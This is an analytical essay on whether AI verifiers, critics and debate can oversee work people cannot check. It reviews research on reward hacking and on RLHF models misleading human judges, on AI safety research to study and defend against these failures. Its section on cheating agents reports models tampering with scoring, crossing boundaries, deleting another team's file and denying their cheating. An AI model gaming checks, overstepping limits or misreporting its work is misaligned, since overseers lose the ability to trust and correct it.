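Science makes progress, so scientists must have some way of telling good work from bad. They repeat experiments, try to build on results and drop the ones that don't hold up, which can take years. The success of science shows that this whole process works, but a training run that needs thousands of quick verdicts would have to rely on a small part of it, such as a few hours of reading.

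Scientists also have to judge only work that people produce. Those people mostly want to be right, and they make kinds of mistakes that other scientists have seen before. Both may be untrue of a model trained to write papers that reviewers like.

Leike's gloomy alternative may already be partly true of conceptual research. He writes in the same essay that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress. If so, his argument gives no reason to expect that people could judge such work when an AI system produces it. But his argument does imply that leaving the work to people wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still have to convince each other.

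## Does checking still work when answers are trained to pass it?

A verifier can be accurate when training starts and unreliable when it ends, even if the verifier itself stays the same, because training changes the answers it checks. Training makes whatever the verifier accepts more common, including the wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose a verifier scores essays from 0 to 100. Its scores are right except on one essay in 10,000, which contains some oddity that earns it 100 although it is worthless. No other essay scores above 95. Someone who tested the verifier on 500 random essays would have a 95% chance of finding no mistakes. But someone who generates many essays and keeps the highest-scoring one is searching for the oddity without knowing it:

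| Essays generated | Chance that the highest-scoring one is worthless |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning goes further, because once a worthless essay earns the top score, the model learns to write more essays like it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better. The amount of reward hacking depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard developers have trained or selected a generator to get answers past a particular verifier.

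### The score rises while quality falls

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the results, then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

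For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the small model's mistakes pull it down. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula using n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher.

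Random errors in scoring alone would not make quality fall. If half the variation in scores is quality and half is luck, as it roughly was for a single NeurIPS reviewer, an answer that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. Choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as the scores rise. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

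More human judgments would help, but perhaps not much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and in that case doubling the gain would take a million. Their theory assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so fresh judgments of the model's latest answers might do better.

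### Grading with a list of criteria

Developers now often grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI model marks as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions using rubric grades from either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models judged the same answers, but its judgments were not used in training.

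At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the marker's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak marker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weak marker's typical mistake was to credit a criterion that was only half met or a point that the answer never made. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger marker was still improving when training ended.

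But a better marker can't make up for a bad rubric. Judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger marker. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem and traced much of it to scoring answers by adding up points, which let a model offset a missed critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Requiring related criteria to be met together improved the answers without reducing how much they covered.

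In all these experiments, the researchers could see quality fall because they had a better judge than the one that gave the rewards. Developers training a model on work that nobody can judge well wouldn't have one. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They had the model answer with access to the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores. But they still needed the panel to show that the warning sign worked.

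### Which mistakes training exploits

Models trained against a flawed verifier exploit some of its mistakes but not others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing one particular word. Training against it cut the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar flaw involving a different word left the rate at 64.3%, and the model never exploited a flaw that worked only half the time. In another experiment the review describes, training collapsed in five runs out of ten, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

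Researchers disagree about whether training preserves the wrong answers that a verifier already accepts or makes them more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training can make them either rarer or more common, depending on how much each update changes the model. Reward hacking increased when the same mistake worked on more problems, but this effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. In ordinary training, all the problems share one model, so a mistake that works on many of them earns rewards repeatedly.

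### What happened when people were the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward imitates human judgments.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one that imitated users' general preferences between chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

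The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges earned more when they were right. For 250 questions per task, they saw outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged right, before → after |
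|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved and misled people far less.

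### A failed replication

The question-answering results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examines the experiment's code. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and in about 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward couldn't favour it. In their reproduction, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

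The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, full passages, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the setup.

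The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judging. The programming results may also have problems, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real judges don't have time to check long texts.

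The ICLR Blogposts critique is convincing about ordinary training, where developers would try to give the model the information it needs to answer. People did accept more of the trained models' wrong outputs, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would cause this. The experiment may be more relevant to problems near the limit of a model's ability, where the model seldom finds the right answer even with all the information. Arguing well for a wrong answer may then be the easiest way to earn a reward.

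### Cheating by current models

Recent tests have found that finished models sometimes cheat without being asked to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be higher, because AISI's AI monitor may have missed some cases.

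In December the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models doing ordinary tasks as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent freed up storage space by deleting a file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon.

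These rates come from scenarios designed to reveal cheating, so they don't measure how often the models cheat in everyday use. But the rates vary widely, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of training a capable model.

A low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the test catches most cheating. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning made unmentioned shortcuts more common.

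### Would research proposals fool their reviewers?

Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research, with people evaluating the results. In the discussion of his *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter objected that selecting proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also selects ones that fool the reviewer. Checking a proposal then loses its advantage over producing one, because the selection favors proposals that the reviewer misjudges.

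Christiano replied that how serious this is varies with the field and with how good the reviewers are. In mathematics, people can recognise far more than they can produce, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgments. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle. The commenter answered that checking is easy only where people already have precise definitions of what they are looking for, and that alignment research doesn't have them yet. Christiano thought people could recognise good definitions more easily than invent them.

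Another argument in the discussion is that wrong proposals that look promising could vastly outnumber right ones. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and only 2^100 of those are right, a promising proposal picked at random would almost certainly be wrong, and making sure that it looked even more promising wouldn't help. Christiano pointed out that the same argument applies to proposals written by people, and that it makes the quality of the reviewing seem irrelevant until the reviewing is almost perfect, which he thought was obviously wrong.

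The counting argument does imply too much. It suggests that most programs that pass a typical set of tests are wrong, because far more wrong programs than right ones could pass. Yet only about 11% of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests were wrong. The error rate depends on how easily a generator can reach each kind of answer, and training can change that. Christiano accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. He expected good work to become the easier way to pass fairly quickly when reviews are long and well-informed critics point out holes. But training needs a great many verdicts, which favours short reviews.

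Leike thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal without help. He wanted AI systems to point out the flaws, which people could then confirm, as Christiano expects.

Critics answer that confirming flaws one by one never shows that all of them have been found. One critic gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. Cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and the critic guessed that designing AES took only about a tenth as much effort. Even so, nobody can prove that AES is secure. Once people stop finding flaws in a plan for a powerful AI system, they still have to decide when it is safe to go ahead.

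Christiano's side has the stronger argument on whether good reviewing helps, and the critics are right that reviewing doesn't show when to stop. How much that matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. A company can repair a faulty program after release, but it may not get the chance to repair a dangerous AI system.

### Error, gaming and deception

People also write proposals with hidden flaws, but these are mostly honest mistakes. Even honest mistakes can mislead a checker when only the highest-scoring answers are selected. Reddy M and Karmakar had an AI judge pick the best of many programs that a model had written without trying to fool anyone. This selection alone created a large gap between the judge's scores and how well the programs worked. When they instructed a model to persuade the judge, the scores did not rise.

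In learned gaming, training makes a model more likely to give wrong answers that pass the check. The model doesn't need to intend this or know that the answers are wrong. The evidence is strong when the judge is an AI model, as in the work of Gao and Mahmoud and their colleagues. When the judge is a person, the evidence rests largely on a disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, although their critics agree that training on user feedback has caused learned gaming in real products. The cheating rates for finished models don't show what caused the cheating, though AISI thinks it depends heavily on how developers trained them.

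A model deceives deliberately if it knows an answer is wrong and gives it because the reviewer will accept it. Gao and colleagues said that their models weren't capable of this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting a model trained on purpose to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on their own model's wrong programs, so a method that catches planted deception may miss misleading answers that arise without such training. The closest evidence of deliberate deception comes from AISI's tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

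If a model has learned one verifier's blind spots, a second verifier with different blind spots can catch many of its wrong answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. But a model that deceives on purpose could also work out what the second verifier will miss.

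## Can AI models help people check work that is beyond them?

Leike's plan was for AI assistants to point out flaws in work that people can't judge alone. The assistants have to notice flaws that people miss, and people have to be able to tell good advice from bad.

### Do models check better than they solve?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap inside a single model. The model answers a set of questions and judges its own answers, and the researchers throw away the ones it rejects. Then

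gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then checks its answers and keeps 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 32 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy among the kept answers is 64%, up from 40%, so the gap is 24 points. A model that keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, even if it sounds confident in its judgments.

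One version of this gap grew steadily with the computing power used in a model's first stage of training. On trivia it was close to zero, probably because a model that misremembers a date can only check it against the same memory. Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is easy to check, but only the largest models had a gap on it, apparently because the smaller ones couldn't carry out the check. Training a model on its own filtered answers stopped helping after two or three rounds.

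A proof gives a model steps to check, not only a final answer. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps as correct. Each model then judged its own steps, and on nearly every problem it judged more of them correctly than it had written correctly.

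That comparison overstates how well the verifier does on hard problems. If a model gets only 20% of its steps right, a verifier that rejects every step without reading it will agree with the experts 80% of the time. A fairer score averages the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so that blind guessing scores 50%. Judging all three models' solutions, GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 83% and Claude 71%. The best models could tell right steps from wrong ones fairly well.

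Weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting wrong steps. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Another model accepted a step in which Gemini showed that an equation held at one point and then assumed it held everywhere. Of the three models that wrote solutions, Claude was the weakest, and its errors were the easiest to catch. Gemini was worse at catching its own errors than the other two models' errors. More thinking time helped a lot, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts hardly helped, which suggests that the quick verdicts shared mistakes.

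Models can also recognise facts that they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it, and they kept that ability longer when training moved on to other things. The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. When it was shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

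This seems to conflict with the trivia result, but the two studies took their wrong answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores. In *Mind the Gap*, the model had to reject its own wrong answers, which are the ones it finds most plausible. In training, a verifier that resembles the generator is closer to the situation in *Mind the Gap*.

A model that checks facts better than it recalls them also isn't necessarily a good filter for a long list of candidates. If GPT-5.4 checked a hundred possible scores for one game at the same error rates, it would accept about twelve wrong scores and have an 80% chance of accepting the right one. Outdated facts cause another problem. After the researchers trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one as well.

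### Writing a check is harder than applying one

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one exception to the usual pattern. Earlier research on the "generative AI paradox", named in 2023, found that models can produce good outputs that they can't reliably tell apart from bad ones.

Chen and colleagues found a different weakness when they gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at listing every word that qualified. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing words.

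Developers increasingly have models write the tests and answer keys that train other models. Models that could judge a program fairly well wrote sets of tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the tests required things the task did not mention. A reviewer may not notice when an answer key is missing right answers. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models spotted wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

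Letting the model reason before answering closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on the word lists, but didn't reliably fix the tests for programs. Discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct worked better. It cut the false rejection rate from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, though most sets were discarded. This method also requires a correct program, which isn't available for a problem that nobody has solved.

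### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that points out flaws in an answer so that a person can judge it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one at OpenAI to criticise summaries. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom when it actually took place in the video game Minecraft. People looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their human writer had added on purpose.

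People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. They didn't become noticeably more gullible, since the summary writers judged 73% of the criticisms made without help to be valid and 71% of those made with it.

Better models make subtler mistakes, so Leike's plan needs critics to improve at least as fast as the answers they criticise. Critics did improve that fast on summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also found more of the flaws in their own. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold, and they hadn't used reinforcement learning to train the models to write or criticise summaries.

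They also found that models could often tell an answer was flawed without being able to name the flaw, and this gap between detecting flaws and naming them didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A bare verdict of "flawed" is little help to someone who can't judge the answer, because they can only take it on trust.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated the critic's reviews, and training rewarded the kind they rated highly. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for in a review.

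CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as its own, with fewer false alarms.

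False alarms may do less damage than they seem to. Suppose 50 programs out of 1,000 have a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 40 bad programs and 190 good ones, so most of its alarms are false. If a reviewer then confirms all the real bugs and believes a tenth of the false alarms, 40 bad programs and 19 good ones are rejected. The share of bad programs among those that pass falls from 5% to about 1%. Losing 19 good programs hardly matters in training. As long as the reviewer can recognize false alarms, their main drawback is the time it takes to check them.

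CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, another contractor read the answer with its criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without the critic, they marked down only 6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged, and contractors may have believed some wrong criticisms. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether the better judgements would train a better model, because running the whole process twice would have cost too much.

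In a more recent study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals, some by human reviewers and some by AI. All three AI reviewers did better than the lowest-rated human on correctness, significance and evidence, and 26% of the issues were ones that no human had raised. But the AI reviewers repeated each other's points far more often than the humans did, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human. The paper recommends using AI alongside human reviewers.

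AI help can also do harm if people receive it on the tasks where the AI is weakest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that gives people the claims an AI checker is less sure about. The AI alone was significantly less accurate than people on those claims, so its verdicts could mislead them. The web pages and quotations it finds could still be useful, because people can read those for themselves.

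### Criticising the criticism

If a critic's argument is too hard to judge, a person could ask for a criticism of the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each further level of criticism is easier to judge than the one before.

The first experiments had people judge other people's answers. On school mathematics questions, participants working alone got 66% right. Those who first saw two other people's answers got 83%, and those who also saw two critiques of the answers got 91%. But each judgement made with critiques drew on the work of five people, and a majority vote among five separate answers scored 82%. In each of five subjects, with 64 questions per subject, judges who saw critiques beat such a vote by one to six questions. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from combining several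 people's work.

The researchers then gave the same people harder questions, with answers and critiques from two Qwen models:

| Questions and model | People alone | Model alone | People shown two answers | Also shown critiques | Also shown critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 46% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
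| English, smaller model | 34% | 52% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People with help did better than people alone, and usually a little better than the model alone. This is encouraging because the models were better at these questions than the people judging them. Most of the gain came from seeing two answers. Critiques added little except for the smaller model's English answers, and the last level lowered accuracy in three of four cases. Each question is worth about 1.6 points, so many of these differences amount to only one or two questions.

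Models gained much less than people when they judged their own critiques. Given one right answer and one wrong one, two small open models chose the right one 42% and 56% of the time, where guessing would average 50%. These models are old, and critics in 2026 are far better, but extra levels of criticism can't help if each level does no better than guessing.

### Debate and interactive proofs

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a weak judge can check claims far beyond its own ability by asking questions. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend says that two balls, identical to you, are red and green. You hold them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped. You repeat this twenty times. If the balls really differ in colour, your friend is always right. If they don't, your friend can only guess, and has less than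 a one in a million chance of being right every time. Twenty right answers are therefore strong evidence that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference yourself.

This is an interactive proof. The judge doesn't need to trust the prover, because the prover can't predict the coin tosses. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a fast judge questioning one all-powerful prover can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, and co-NP includes claims that a program has no flaw.

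These proofs work only for questions stated in exact mathematical form. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a version that might work with human judges and ordinary arguments. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge rewards the more convincing system.

Suppose one debater, Ann, says that a million entries in a company's accounts add up to a certain total, and another, Bob, says they don't. Ann gives a total for each half of the entries. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the two new totals must be wrong too, so Bob points to a wrong one. Ann splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single entry, which the judge can look up without checking the other entries. A sum of 2^100 entries would take only 100 rounds.

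In theory, debate with perfect players also covers all of PSPACE, but only under demanding assumptions. Bob has to be able to work out the subtotals himself to know which half is wrong. A real model might be sure that a long argument is mistaken without being able to say where. The judge also has to get the last entry right, and Ann will put her false figure where the judge is most likely to misread it. Finally, the question has to break into parts with definite answers, and a question about whether a policy is wise may not.

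The debaters must also really oppose each other. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. They also warn that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Wen, Lou and colleagues note that it looked promising in two studies, one of them with human judges. Both studies used questions about passages of text. Other researchers found only limited benefits when they tried a wider range of reasoning tasks.

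Judges' accuracy can also be a misleading measure of success. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge who believes whatever a model says. Since current models usually answer easy questions correctly, this judge would be very accurate, but a model trained by the judge would get the same reward for lying. They propose measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the truth than for a false answer. If the judge gives a true answer a probability of 80% after hearing a model argue for it, and a false answer 60% after hearing a model argue for it, the advantage is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. This is the right thing to measure for training because it shows which answer the reward favours.

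By a similar measure, debate did better than every other method tested. The judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and some of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. The truth had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive. Letting the judge question a single model worked worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because that model could persuade the judge. But the test used only 100 primary-school arithmetic problems, so it is weak evidence about questions far beyond the judge's ability.

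### As the gap in ability widens

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how fast oversight fails as the supervised system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

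They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by how often people preferred their answers on a public website. For an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability, they estimated these rates of success:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the traitor among the players | 13.5% |
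| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this distance, the judge in debate was barely better than chance. Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge guessing at random is right half the time.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose that an overseer beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 400 rating points, and that the final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer. Overseeing it directly works 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step works 76% of the time, and the chance that all four work is 0.76^4, or 33%. With eight steps, each step is more likely to work, but the chance that all of them work falls to 27%. The chain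 helps a lot, but it can't make oversight reliable if an overseer sometimes loses even to an equally able opponent.

In three of the games, greater ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. Backdoor Code was the exception. More capable attackers there were better at writing backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

The percentages are unreliable as forecasts for real systems because they depend on the rules of each game, the models acted deceptively only because the researchers told them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The general pattern is more believable. Success depends on the gap in ability between overseer and opponent, so oversight that works on today's models may not work on much stronger ones unless the overseers improve too.

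### Research or routine engineering?

The argument's fourth step is that developers need no new research into overseeing AI systems that are more capable than people. Critics and debate came out of that kind of research, so if developers need them, the step is wrong as stated.

A defender of the argument could reply that much of this research had become ordinary engineering by 2026. Pandit and colleagues cite several projects from 2023 to 2025 that used models to reward individual steps of reasoning, and Chen and colleagues describe models writing tests and answer keys for training. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in much the same way as ChatGPT, so a developer who wants one model to review another's code can use existing methods.

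The reply is convincing when a person can test the critic's claims, for example by running a program on an input that the critic says will break it. For these cases the research is largely finished, and developers can use the results without doing more research themselves.

The evidence that AI critics can help people check work beyond their ability is much less convincing when the critic offers only an argument. Recursive critique and debate are meant for that situation, but the evidence for them comes from exam questions and arithmetic problems with known answers. These methods may also become less reliable once developers train models against them.

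Planting flaws, as CriticGPT's trainers did, is one way to find out how much a critic misses on work that nobody can fully check. But people can only plant flaws they can think of. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant subtler ones, which might be closer to the mistakes that models make.

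## How much valuable work is checkable, and do skills learned there carry over?

Developers need critics and debate only for work that ordinary checks can't cover. If such work were a small share of what people want from AI, training on checkable tasks could provide most of what they want. The share probably looks smaller in everyday experience than it is, because people mostly notice, test and delegate work they can check.

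### Why checkable work looks so common

A convincing example of AI success has to be one where everybody can see that the AI succeeded. A decoded letter works well, but good advice about whether to change careers doesn't, because nobody knows how the other career would have gone.

Benchmark designers have the same difficulty. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks in a job are easy to check, and designers can use 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. The benchmark will contain 24 tasks that are easy to check for every 3.5 that are not, so about 87% of it will be easy to check, compared with 30% of the job.

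*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that long software projects contain more fuzzy work than HCAST, a set of software tasks used to estimate how long a piece of work AI can finish. It calls a task fuzzy if the goal is unclear or if it's hard to tell whether somebody has met it. If so, progress on HCAST would overstate progress on long projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a similar problem with GDPval in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). OpenAI built this expensive benchmark from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. Models soon matched the experts, but AI's effect on the economy remained small. Slow adoption could explain part of that gap, but Epoch attributes much of it to benchmarks needing tidy tasks that can be graded quickly and often.

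Outsourcing also favors checkable work. A company that hires a freelancer has to describe the job and then judge whether the result is good enough to pay for. If nobody at the company can do these things, it will probably keep the job in-house or give it to someone it already trusts.

### But people delegate almost everything

One reply is that modern economies couldn't work if people were bad at judging what they buy. Few people could perform surgery or wire a house, yet those who pay for either mostly get good results. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggested that Wentworth and Christiano must disagree about organisations and markets in general, so there should be easier ways to test their views than arguing about air conditioners.

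People's willingness to delegate work is good evidence that workable checks exist for most trades, but weaker evidence that the customer can apply them. A homeowner can see that the lights come on, but relies on the electrician's licence and a building inspector for the wiring inside the walls. An AI developer would want to train on the inspector's verdicts, which are slow to collect.

Figures on how people use AI don't show how much work is checkable either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended, which includes advice, brainstorming and creative writing. But the person who asked can often tell whether an explanation helped, and the estimate measures how often people make such requests, not how valuable the answers are. A program can also easily measure some things of doubtful value, such as time spent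 watching videos, which Karpathy lists alongside mathematics and code as something AI can learn to optimise.

### What makes a task hard to check

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that he is 90% sure of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt, as quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, is mainly about tasks that people can't easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR, or writing a novel.

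Mars missions, CRISPR research and novels are hard to check for different reasons. A Mars mission is very expensive and may get only one attempt. Biologists can repeat a CRISPR experiment, but they needed years to learn how useful CRISPR was. Readers can finish a novel in a week and still disagree decades later about how good it is.

| Why checking is hard | Example | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
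| It takes a lot of paid work | Auditing every transaction of a large company | Pay for the audit |
| Few people have the expertise | Judging a translation from a language with 50 fluent readers | Hire them now, and train more over several years |
| The result comes late | Whether a paint will protect a bridge for 30 years | Test many bridges at once, but not make 30 years pass sooner |
| Nobody can repeat the event | Whether a central bank was right to raise interest rates in a crisis | Build simulations, which may be wrong |
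| People disagree about what is good | Which of two novels is better | Collect more opinions, without settling the question |

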